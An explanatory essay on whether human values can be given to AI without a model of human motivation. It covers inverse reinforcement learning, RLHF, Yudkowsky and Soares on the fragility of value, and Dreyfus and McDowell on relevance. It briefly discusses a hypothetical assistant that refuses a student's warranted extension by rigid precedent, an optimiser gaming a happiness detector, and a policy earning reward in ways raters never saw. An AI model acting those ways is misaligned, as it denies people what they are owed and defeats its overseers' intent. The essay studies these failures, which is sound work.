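# Can human values be specified to artificial agents without a model of human motivation?

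## What the question means and how machines are taught values

Value alignment is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make machines act in keeping with what people care about. Researchers either write the values down for the machine or have it infer them from people's choices, ratings or writings. Both methods require working out what matters to a person from their words or behaviour. A model of motivation is an account of how a person's behaviour comes from what matters to them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have offered many such accounts but agree on none. It therefore matters in practice whether designers can give a machine human values without settling on one.

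We can define the terms with a hypothetical example. A household robot spends a year in an old woman's kitchen. A chipped cup sits at the back of her cupboard. She never drinks from it or mentions it, and she hardly looks at it, but she would grieve if the robot threw it out while tidying.

Suppose a woman drinks her tea from a sound mug every morning and leaves a damaged cup where it is. Her choice shows a preference, a ranking of one option above another, for the mug when drinking tea. A value is what a person cares about, whether or not their choices have shown it. She values the cup, though nothing she has done at breakfast in a year shows it. The cup also has significance, meaning that it matters to someone, but almost no salience, which is how strongly a feature of a situation draws someone's attention. An alarming headline on her tablet has high salience but little significance, since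 she cannot help reading it but has forgotten it by lunch. A robot that judged what matters to her by counting her glances would protect the headlines and discard the cup she values.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, distinguishes revealed preferences, which people act on, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed, and traces the distinction to mid-century economics. People choose under constraint or give up one value for another, and a record of their choices does not show the reasons. Alignment research often ignores this difference between what people choose and what they value. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They drew the sample from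 papers citing four well-known works on training assistants with human feedback, so the figures describe the branch of the field that grew out of human feedback better than the whole field. Two readers of the same paper also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined value.

### Writing the values down

In the older of the two routes, specification, designers state what the machine should pursue. The classic objection is that short statements fail. *Complexity of value*, a reference article by the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, last revised in 2016, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to want for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky argues that freedom can't be dropped from the list just because it often makes people happier. A powerful machine that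 sought only happiness would have no reason to give people freedom if it could produce happy brains directly.

Yudkowsky divides the thesis into three claims: human values contain a great many independent facts, no simple principle generates them all, and they are fragile, so a description with a small part missing may secure almost none of what people wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 bytes described a worthwhile life exactly. A machine working from 950 of them might produce nothing of worth, for example because the missing part was the requirement that someone be there to experience it. Yudkowsky concedes that no single demonstration refutes every proposed simple principle, because people have proposed so many. He expects them all to fail mainly because, according to information theory, no method can compress most 1,000-byte strings into a very short rule. He treats past failures,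 such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to the compression of sensory information, only as a further warning.

His older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows the mechanism. A man in a wheelchair has a device that brings about any outcome he specifies. His mother is in a burning building, and he asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window. The request sounded complete to him because he would never have considered the plans it failed to exclude.

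In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) applies the same reasoning to a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and posture, then building a machine to produce as much of it as possible. Soares answers that the easiest way to satisfy the recogniser is to manufacture many small mechanical figures with happy expressions. If designers required real humans, the machine might drug them; if they forbade drugs, it might stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. Each fix blocks one method without changing the machine's goal. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

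These older arguments were made about a particular kind of machine. Yudkowsky defines the thesis for one that must do right "without further looking at humans", so its specification has to contain everything it needs. A language model given a short written principle is a different case, because it interprets the principle using whatever it has already learned from human text. Experiments are needed to determine what it has learned and how much. If values are complex, the older arguments do establish that the information has to come from somewhere, and that a designer's page of rules is too short to contain it.

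Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, yet engineers can train a system to do it. Soares concluded that perhaps they can also train a system to recognise what people value, and most of the field went on to agree. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 articles, reports a long-standing division of such methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. Hybrids are common in practice. Developers write the criteria, and people or other models then judge which of two outputs meets them better.

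### Learning the values from people

In reinforcement learning, a state is one possible situation, such as the kitchen at eight in the morning with the cup in the cupboard. An action is something an agent can do in that state. A reward function gives each state or action a number, and researchers use it to represent what the agent is trying to achieve. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it.

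Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), set this up as a problem of weighing evidence. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function R, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

They wanted a probability for each candidate reward function rather than a single best guess, because behaviour usually fits several. In their four-state example, at least three quite different reward functions account for the same policy.

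The rule cannot run without the term P(behaviour | R), which states how someone with a given reward function would act. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that their policy does not change over time. They allowed for mistakes by letting the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

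The value of an action here includes the reward it leads to later. The parameter β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person takes the better option. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula it resembles. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making, usually applied with one fixed β for all the data.

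Suppose tea from the intact mug is worth 2 to the old woman and tea from the chipped cup is worth 1. With β = 1, the formula gives exp(2) = 7.39 for the mug and exp(1) = 2.72 for the cup, so she takes the mug with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. With β = 5, that probability rises to 99.3%, and with β = 0 she picks at random.

The robot now learns from her choices, starting with two reward functions that it treats as equally likely. In one, the mug is better by one unit, and in the other, the two vessels are equally good. With β = 1, seeing her take the mug on one morning raises the probability that the mug is better from 50% to 59%, and ten such mornings raise it to 98%, so the method works well so far.

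Then add a reward function in which the mug is better by a unit and, besides that, the presence of the cup in the house is worth another 100. Whichever vessel she drinks from, the cup is still in the house after breakfast, so the mug now scores 102 and the cup 101. Only the difference between the options affects the formula. The predicted choices are exactly what they were before, and no number of breakfasts will tell the robot whether the cup matters. (Mathematicians have proved far more general results about how behaviour underdetermines values.)

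The robot could also look at other evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the exponential formula covers much more than demonstrations, provided that each piece of behaviour is treated as a choice from a set of options. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. Even the state of a home is informative, since someone chose to line up the shoes at the entrance. By the same reasoning, a chipped cup that has survived thirty years of clear-outs is evidence of her attachment to it, but only if she considered throwing it away. If she had forgotten it was there, its survival would be no sign of attachment. Jeon and colleagues warn that where nobody observes the set of options, the designer may get it wrong, and the inferred reward may then be worse.

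Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models to be helpful, uses the same formula with the options in plain view. A person sees two outputs and picks one. The model of that choice is

P(first output preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two outputs. Statisticians know it as the Bradley-Terry model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that it is the exponential formula with β set to 1. The reward function is a neural network. Training adjusts it until the recorded comparisons come out as probable as possible, and a further round of training then pushes the language model's policy towards outputs with high reward. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted gap in reward is about 1. The gap would be the same if all the raters mildly favoured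 A and sometimes slipped, if 27 of them really wanted something else, or if those 27 had failed to notice a mistake in B.

### How much of a model is already there

The formula is thus a thin model of motivation. It treats people as pursuing a single quantity, falling short of it at random, and erring less when more is at stake. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) ranks it among the simplest departures from the assumption that people are fully rational. Removing β and treating every choice as exactly the best one is equivalent to making β infinite, which is a stronger assumption about people.

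Smart and colleagues go further, arguing that anyone who adopts the preference framework accepts at a minimum that values are individual, rational, static, abstract and of a single kind. Only some of this follows from the mathematics. A policy that never changes suggests fixed values. But assigning one number to each option requires only that the person can weigh the options against each other, and the number may still combine different kinds of value, such as friendship, health and a dead husband's cup. The formula leaves out where the number comes from.

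The task might require any of three grades of motivational model. One is an error model, which describes how a person's choices depart from what would best serve their values. A simple example is the exponential formula, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes captures a person's inability to maximise the true reward but not how they learn or explore. Richer error models add specific failings. *Human irrationality* (2021), for instance, simulates people who are averse to losses and people who grab the immediate reward. Some evidence suggests that a crude error model can work well. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), overestimating β, the formula's rationality parameter, does particular harm to the inferred reward, but a formula with β estimated from data can approximate many known systematic biases. However, the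 survey of RLHF notes that β cannot be identified from any amount of choice data unless the rewards for some calibration cases are already known.

An attention model describes what the person noticed and how they understood the situation when they chose. The old woman may leave a new mug on the shelf because she dislikes it or because she has not seen it, but an error model with one β explains both cases using only reward and noise. Jeon and colleagues' option sets are a small step towards an attention model, since they record what the person is supposed to have been choosing between.

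A source model describes why things matter to a person, in terms of needs, feelings, reasons or history. Suppose the cup belonged to the woman's husband. A robot that knows this can work out that an identical new cup would be no replacement, and that his reading glasses in the hall drawer deserve the same care. It could work out neither from the instruction to keep the cup alone. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar invented case. A digital assistant refuses a student's request for a thesis extension after a family emergency because its user has always refused such requests, but this time the user would have said yes. The assistant had the precedents but not the values behind them. The parties to the dispute disagree about whether it needed a theory of those values or only more precedents of the right sort.

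Any of the grades may be explicit or implicit. Designers write down an explicit model, as they do when they choose the exponential formula. An implicit model forms inside a trained system without anyone stating it. A language model trained on thousands of letters and novels about widows may predict quite well what the cup means, although no engineer wrote anything about grief into it. So the claim that machines can do without a model of motivation may mean that designers need not write one, or that the system need not contain one, and the first could be true while the second is false. The answer may also differ by grade. Learning from choices might require an error model in every case and an attention model in many, while a source model might help only in situations unlike any in the data.

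### Representing values and being moved by them

A system can represent human values accurately and have no tendency to act on them. A thief who plans to hold a cup to ransom understands what it means to its owner, and his plan depends on that understanding. Soares illustrates the point with evolution. People have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without feeling that they have gone wrong. Similarly, a machine clever enough to see what its designers intended need not do it. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky insists that his argument was always about what it takes to make a powerful machine want the right things, not about what such a machine could predict or understand.

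Ordinary users also draw this distinction. When Hegemann and colleagues had 607 people rate AI systems in a range of scenarios, the answers fell into two groups, one about whether the system seemed to understand what mattered to its user and the other about whether its actions reflected what mattered to the user. A separate sample of 259 people confirmed the split. The scale measures users' impressions, so it cannot show what goes on inside a system.

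In RLHF, the distinction corresponds to two stages of training. The fitted reward function represents, however crudely, what people want, and the later training of the policy is supposed to make the system act on that representation. A better model of motivation would improve the reward function, but it would not by itself correct a policy that had learned to earn the reward in a way the raters never saw.

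## Philosophical arguments that values cannot be added to neutral facts

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from neutral descriptions of situations and then assigns a number to each. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study experience from the point of view of the person having it, object that people do not begin with neutral facts, and that someone who does cannot recover what matters to people by adding values afterwards. Analytic philosophers have a related argument about whether a person could learn to apply a word such as "cruel" without understanding what bothers people about cruelty.

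These philosophers doubt that any list, however long, would include everything people care about. Both arguments therefore go further than Yudkowsky's objection to short lists, which leaves open whether a long enough list would.

### From Heidegger's hammer to Dreyfus's computers

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argues that people perceive things as already meaningful, and denies that they meet a naked thing and then "stick a value on it". A carpenter reaches for a hammer without first perceiving an object with a certain weight and colour and then judging it useful. If he notices its weight at all, he notices that it is too heavy for the job. Likewise, people hear a cart creaking or a motorcycle passing, and it takes an artificial effort to hear a bare noise. The hammer makes sense to the carpenter because he uses it to nail boards together for a roof,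 and the roof makes sense because somebody needs shelter from bad weather. In Heidegger's view, theorists who explain useful things by adding value to bare objects have assumed the bare objects from the start and explained nothing.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned these observations into a prediction about computers. *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001) recounts that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told him in the early 1960s that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. They were impressed by symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols that stand for facts. Dreyfus replied that facts do not come ready-made. The same haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus concluded that a person's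 grasp of the whole determines what the details mean and even how they look. *Dreyfus on AI* (Sharkey, 2023) repeats another of his examples, in which a child told "Stay near me" in a crowd must keep close, while an astronaut told the same thing by a fellow astronaut on the moon may be a mile away.

We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. People ordinarily meet things as already mattering in some way, and they reach neutral descriptions only later, by leaving that out.
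2. What a feature of a situation means, and whether it is relevant, depends on the whole situation and on what someone is trying to do in it.
3. A value written down as a property of a thing ("this cup is precious") is one more fact about the thing, so its relevance depends on the situation too.
4. A rule for deciding when that fact is relevant needs another rule for deciding when the first one applies, and so on without end.
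5. People escape this regress because they already have needs, skills and a share in a common way of life, and they do not hold these as a list of facts.
6. A machine that has only facts, values stated as facts, and rules therefore cannot escape it.

The steps support the conclusion that a machine to which nothing matters cannot act intelligently. They also support a separate conclusion, that nobody can give a machine human values as a list of properties. This second conclusion could still be true even if a machine turned out to be highly intelligent.

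Someone could accept step 1 and still expect a list of values to work. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books explains why with an example from astronomy. Differential equations describe the movements of the planets, although the planets do not solve equations. Similarly, a neutral theory might predict what people will find important even if nobody consults a theory to find it important. Brey reports that Dreyfus himself separated two assumptions. The psychological assumption is that human thought works by formal rules. The epistemological assumption is only that formal rules can express whatever people know, however they came to know it. Designers who write down values need only the epistemological assumption, so the case against their approach depends on steps 3 to 5.

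### The regress of relevance

In 1973 Marvin Minsky proposed that computers store everyday knowledge in frames. A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the details and default entries for what usually happens. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls objecting that a computer must recognise that it is at a birthday party and not in a restaurant before it can use its birthday frame to see that gifts matter and payment does not. If it needs another frame to recognise parties, something has to select that frame too. Attaching functions or values to the objects does not help, he argues, because these are further facts, and the computer still has to know which facts matter at the moment.

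The kitchen robot from the previous section has the same problem. Suppose its designers specify that the chipped cup is precious. This doesn't settle whether the robot should dust the cup, hand it to a visiting grandchild, or grab it instead of the old woman's medicine when a shelf gives way. The designers might add that precious things should stay where they are unless they are in danger. The robot would then need to determine whether a loose bracket, a toddler, or a nephew who has offered to sell a few old things online counts as a danger. The old woman would easily answer all of these questions, though she has never thought about them.

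The history of symbolic AI gives this some support. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, looks back on years of work to write common sense down. Minsky had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough. Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU obeyed commands about a simplified world of blocks, lost faith in the project and began teaching Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. These failures are good evidence that hand-written lists of facts are hard to make and fail easily, but weaker evidence that such lists are impossible, since the researchers may have lacked computing power or a better method.

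Dreyfus's case for impossibility relied on step 5. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he held that the regress ends in the fact that people who share a way of life go on in the same way, rather than in a final rule. The review accepts that there are such facts but argues that they may be explicable. They might belong to the whole human species or vary between cultures, and psychology or zoology might explain them. Dreyfus gives no reason to think them inexplicable, and if someone can explain them, a programmer may be able to model them in a machine, at least roughly. This reply seems logically sound to me, but it changes the designer's task from adding values to the list to building a model of motivation, since the designer must now model whatever in people makes the list intelligible.

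### Needs that become definite only when something meets them

Step 5 relies heavily on needs. A thirsty person does not consult a rule to find out that water is relevant. Dreyfus argued that listing the needs and letting the machine work out the rest would also fail. He drew on the philosopher Samuel Todes's idea that people often feel a lack without knowing what they lack, and find out only when something satisfies them. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before they met. Once he loves her, he does need her, and it seems to him that he has found what he was missing all along. Dreyfus thinks this impression is misleading, because the need had no definite object until she satisfied it.

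Ramachandran and Amir's version of inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour as evidence of a reward function that already exists. If Dreyfus is right, part of what a person will value does not exist yet when the machine observes them, so their past behaviour could not reveal it. An engineer might answer that the man always had a disposition to be happy with certain kinds of partner, and that a reward function can describe a disposition. Such a function might predict which introductions would go well, but it would also imply that after the wedding an equally suitable woman could replace his wife. The engineer can fix this by letting the reward depend on the man's history, but then the machine has to know how people form attachments, and that knowledge belongs to a source model.

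In "Self-Interpreting Animals" (1985), the philosopher Charles Taylor ties values even more closely to people. He argues that nobody can say what makes a situation shameful without mentioning people who care about their dignity and how others see them, so a detached observer could not list shamefulness among the situation's features. He also holds that people's understanding of their feelings partly makes the feelings what they are. Suppose a woman feels guilty about leaving her job and then realizes that she owed her employer nothing. The guilt itself fades or turns into something else, so she has done more than relabel the same feeling. On this view, asking people to state their values can change those values. This is a serious problem for a specification that designers write once and never update. It is less serious for a machine that keeps learning from the same person, although the machine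 may influence the values it is trying to learn.

### Whether a machine must care in order to act intelligently

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. One of his examples is a sentence about a person who left a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. Grammatically, "it" could refer to the bathtub, but readers take it to mean the raincoat because they know why someone would put a wet raincoat there. Another example is a fable in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later proposes that they forget the matter, the snake refuses because neither of them can forget such a loss. Haugeland thought that a reader who cared about nothing would miss the point.

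Present systems are a hard test for this claim. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements beyond that point. Someone who spends two working days on a software problem has to decide repeatedly which files, error messages and earlier attempts are relevant. If the regress stopped every machine without needs, a machine should fail on much shorter tasks than this.

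Defenders of Dreyfus can reply that his 1972 book was about computers that follow programmed rules, whereas language models acquire their abilities by training, so they are not strictly counterexamples to it. This defends the book but not Haugeland's broader claim about caring. They can also appeal to Dreyfus and Dreyfus's distinction between a universe, a set of related facts, and a world, a body of purposes, skills and practices that gives human activity its sense. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear tests of success, so perhaps they belong to a universe. But programs contain names, comments and requests written by people with purposes, and a system that ignored those purposes would do badly.

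Language models may well borrow their sense of relevance from the people who wrote their training text, but accepting this explanation means giving up most of the original claim. If a machine can learn second-hand which things are relevant, it does not need to care about anything to act intelligently. A defender could instead insist that any system able to do two days of skilled work must have come to care about something. The claim would then survive, but it would no longer imply that there is any task machines cannot do.

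The review argued that some of the abilities Dreyfus thought essential, such as telling what matters in a problem from what doesn't, amount to little more than the ability to solve the problem, which he had not shown machines must lack. Others were kinds of experience, such as the feeling that a problem suddenly falls into place, which machines may lack but which he had not shown they need. The review also called it absurd to require that a machine match human intelligence in everything before it counts as intelligent, and expected that machines would fail in unfamiliar ways.

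Schuering and Schmid reached a verdict more favourable to Dreyfus in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024). They grant that AI systems come close to displaying common sense and ethical reasoning, but hold that the systems only predict what to do and do not know what they are doing. Taylor had already given a basis for this kind of reply in "The Concept of a Person" (1985). He argued that agents are beings to whom things matter, that a machine has purposes only through its designers and users, and that performance is therefore the wrong test. Because this view is consistent with anything machines go on to do, it gives a designer no reason to expect a machine to misjudge what people value.

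### What Dreyfus said about machines that learn

The conclusion about specification concerned lists, and engineers now seldom rely on lists alone. Dreyfus was among the first to see that learning might escape his objections. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that if multilayer neural networks lived up to their promise, researchers would have to stop believing that intelligent behaviour requires a theory of the domain. A child who plays with water and blocks for years may simply learn what typical liquids and solids do, and might learn about the social world in the same way.

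They supported the point with a small network that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. Hinton did not give the network the features people use to describe families, such as generation and nationality. After training, a few of its units corresponded roughly to these features, but most had no meaning that anyone could name. An observer can always invent names for the patterns the units detect, but learning one more association changes what some units detect, so the names do not describe a fixed structure in the domain. A network that had learned human values in this way might contain no list of values. Sharkey, who thinks that understanding consists of conscious acts, complains that Dreyfus became too receptive to networks and so reduced intelligence to electrical events.

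Dreyfus's sympathy had limits, however. A network has to generalise by treating new inputs as it treated old ones of the same type, and he and his brother asked what counts as the same type. Suppose a network has to sort remarks into teasing and cruelty, and ten yes-or-no features describe each remark. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions. If people label 200 of these, each of the other 824 could still be either teasing or cruelty, so there are 2⁸²⁴ ways of sorting the remarks that agree with all the labels, a number with 249 digits. When the network classifies a new remark as teasing and people call it cruel, the labels alone do not show that it made a mistake, because it may have followed a different rule that also fits them.

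Designers can narrow the choice by building a network that can learn only certain kinds of rule. Dreyfus and Dreyfus answer that the network then displays the designer's intelligence about one context and will not adapt to others. For a network to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, they thought, it "must share our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a body much like ours. (The claim that needs come from living bodies has a literature of its own.)

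Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrast a network that learns from its own experience with one whose trainer specifies the associations. Language models, now the usual case, fit neither description. They learn mostly from text in which millions of people describe, excuse and complain about what others did. No single trainer specified those associations, and the model did not live through the events. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also say that human goals come partly from an ongoing culture, and text records some of a culture's goals. Their argument therefore does not show that a language model must generalise wrongly. It does show that a model's agreement with people on the training cases is poor evidence that it will agree with them elsewhere, whether its values were learned or listed.

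### McDowell's argument about evaluative words

The philosopher John McDowell arrived at the same problem from a debate about moral language. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe facts. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", "kind" and "courageous", are difficult for this view because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. Non-cognitivists usually respond by dividing each concept into a description and an attitude, so that a person who calls an act cruel has noticed some neutral feature of it and added disapproval. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that this account implies someone could master the word without evaluating anything.

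In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell tests this division by imagining an outsider who has no idea why a community cares about cruelty. If the division works, the outsider could still learn the neutral feature and then predict which new acts the community would call cruel. McDowell doubts that there need be any such feature. He accepts that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral respect, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. But supervenience does not require the cruel acts to share a neutral feature that sets them apart from other acts, so an outsider with a very long list of them, described neutrally, might find none. The outsider might have to understand the word "cruel" and the concern behind it to see what the acts have in common.

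McDowell thinks people resist this because they assume that anyone who uses a word consistently must be following a pattern that exists independently of human reactions. He uses Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to weaken this assumption. A pupil who has learned to add two might write 1,000, 1,004, 1,008 and sincerely believe that he is going on as before. Even in arithmetic, no further instruction can rule out such misunderstandings, and people agree because they share a sense of what is natural.

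Väyrynen notes in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice. McDowell has no positive argument that cruel acts lack a neutral pattern, and according to Väyrynen nobody else has offered a direct one either. Väyrynen also separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a person who knows the meaning of "cruel" does not thereby know any neutral rule for applying it. The second is that no neutral pattern unites cruel acts, not even one that investigation might discover. McDowell's remarks about rules support the first claim much better than the second. Only the second would be a problem for machine learning, since a network can use a regularity that isn't part of a word's meaning.

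Väyrynen mainly argues that evaluative words are not special in this respect. If we cannot state a pattern for "cruel" without using evaluative terms, we probably cannot state one for many ordinary words without using those words or close relatives of them. This may be true of "pain" and "belief", since very different physical states might underlie the same state of mind. Engineers cannot write down a neutral rule for "cat" either, as the previous section noted, yet trained systems recognise cats. The lack of a rule that anyone can state therefore does not by itself show that a machine cannot learn a word.

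### The reply from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attack the claim about patterns in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). Children learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new cases, and other speakers largely agree with them. If the acts that fall under a word had nothing in common at the descriptive level, the cases children learned from would not help them judge new ones, and the agreement would be inexplicable. They conclude that there must be a descriptive pattern, though they do not claim that anybody can state it. People recognise faces without being able to say how, and moral words might work in a similar way.

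McDowell could answer that the cases have cruelty in common, and that people who understand the concern can see it. Jackson and his colleagues would ask how. By supervenience, cruelty never varies unless something descriptive varies too, so people who detect it reliably must be responding to descriptive differences of some kind.

The two sides are closer if psychological facts count as descriptive. Perhaps cruel acts are alike only in how they affect creatures with human needs and feelings, and in how they strike those creatures. An observer who recorded only words and movements would then find no pattern, as McDowell says. An observer who also recorded what the people involved feared, hoped for and felt might find one, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith could call that pattern descriptive. McDowell's followers would still say that settling some psychological questions, such as whether a remark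 humiliated someone, sometimes requires an evaluation.

The reply from finite learning is also of limited use to a machine's designer. Given that people agree on new cases, it shows that a pattern exists, but not that another kind of learner would pick the same pattern from the same cases. The calculation about the ten features shows how many other patterns fit those cases.

### Telling teasing from cruelty

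Suppose a company wants a system to flag cruel remarks in a school's messages but leave teasing alone. Teachers label some cases for it:

| Remark | Background | Did the target laugh? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Well done, Professor" | She corrects everyone's grammar | Yes | Teasing |
| "Well done, Professor" | He has just had to repeat a year | Yes | Cruel |
| "Here comes Speedy" | She finished last in her first race and is proud of finishing | No | Teasing |
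| "Here comes Speedy" | He has started wearing a leg brace | Yes | Cruel |

If the system receives only the words and the laughter, the first two cases have identical inputs but different labels. By supervenience, the cases must also differ in some other way, and here the difference is the repeated year. The company might therefore record whether a remark refers to a recent failure. But the remark in the third case does refer to one, and the teachers call it teasing. So the company also records whether the target is proud of what happened, and then needs another feature for the next awkward case.

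McDowell's argument suggests that this will continue without the records ever forming a pattern. A system trained on them may do well on messages like those it has seen but fail when the same concern takes an unfamiliar form. Suppose the school's system is moved to a care home, where a retired teacher is losing her memory. Her old colleagues still call her "Professor", as they have for thirty years. The nickname now touches on a painful loss, so it looks bad by the standards of the school cases. Yet it may comfort her, and dropping it might be cruel. A person who understands why people mind humiliation could see this after very few examples.

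On Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view, a system that failed in the care home would have failed for an ordinary reason, such as too few cases, records that left out what the teachers were responding to, or a way of learning that favoured the wrong similarities. With enough cases and full enough descriptions, a suitable learner could in principle find the pattern that people find and apply it in the care home too.

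A researcher could test these predictions by training two systems only on school messages and scoring them on messages from care homes. The first would receive bare records of who wrote what, and the second would also receive accounts of what the people involved cared about and how the remark affected them. If the first system's errors on the care-home messages fell steadily to a low level as the number of school cases grew, McDowell's suspicion would look mistaken for this word. If its errors stayed high while the second system's fell, the pattern would seem to depend on people's concerns. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept that result as well, since they never claimed that a pattern would be detectable in a thin description.

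If a system succeeded, McDowell's followers would not have to concede, because they could say that it had grasped the concern behind the word. The system would then contain an implicit source model of humiliation, but it need not share the concern, like the thief who holds the cup to ransom. Language models are natural systems to examine because they are trained on many accounts of humiliation, and researchers have begun to test whether they pick out what matters morally in a new case.

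## Arguments from living bodies and their needs

Dreyfus held that people's needs determine what is relevant to them, but he took it for granted that living things have needs. Researchers on embodied and enactive cognition try to explain where needs come from. They hold that an animal's thinking depends on its body. Enactive researchers add that an organism gives its surroundings significance by acting to stay alive. Sugar, for example, is significant as food only to an organism that must eat to survive. If all significance begins this way, a machine that is not alive may lack something that neither a list of values nor a record of choices can supply.

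### Why anything matters to an organism

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis for the way a living system makes its own parts. A cell builds enzymes and a membrane from food. The enzymes drive the reactions that make more enzymes, and the membrane holds everything together. If the cycle stops, the cell dies. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, contrast cells with hurricanes and candle flames, which also keep their form while energy flows through them but do not make their own parts. Homeostasis is the more limited idea that an animal keeps internal states, such as its temperature and blood sugar, within the narrow range in which its body works.

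Jaeger and colleagues derive a minimal standard of good and bad from self-production, by which the right thing for any organism to do is what keeps it alive. A bacterium can meet this standard without being aware of anything. It swims towards sugar and away from toxins because ancestors that did so survived, and it still goes wrong when a new danger is present where the sugar is most concentrated. Jaeger and colleagues trace all motivation to fragility and mortality, and argue that a system that cannot die or be damaged has no reason to act.

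An organism cannot learn to avoid a fatal action by trying it. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of the vicarious selector to explain how organisms avoid such actions. A vicarious selector is an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before it can do harm. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Evolution later added fear and foresight, and in people, beliefs and social norms also act as selectors. Heylighen stresses that these selectors work separately and often conflict, and that nothing in the organism adds them up into a single score.

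These arguments may explain why people value things at all, but they give a designer much less help with what a particular person values. Nobody could deduce from the need to survive that an old widow would grieve for a chipped cup. Heylighen could answer that her attachment comes from selectors for bonding, which helped her ancestors raise children. That is plausible, but a designer would learn about her attachment by studying widows rather than metabolism. People can also follow a selector where it no longer serves survival, as they do when they have sex using contraception.

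### What water is worth to a thirsty animal

Thirst is a need that researchers can describe exactly. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each bodily variable, such as water or glucose, a set point, which is its ideal level. The animal's drive is its distance from all the set points together, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

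drive = (sum of |set point − level|ⁿ over all the variables)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises and how needs interact. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the squared distance from its set point. Suppose the set point for water is 10 and an animal drinks two units.

| Water level before | Drive before | Water level after | Drive after | Reward |
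|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 | +20 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

An observer who first meets the animal at level 4 might assign water a fixed reward of 20. At level 9, this observer would expect the animal to drink eagerly, but the animal is indifferent. At level 10, the observer would give water to an animal that is better off without it. No other fixed number would work either, because the true reward is positive at level 4, zero at level 9 and negative at level 10. An observer who knows the set point and the current level gets all three cases right.

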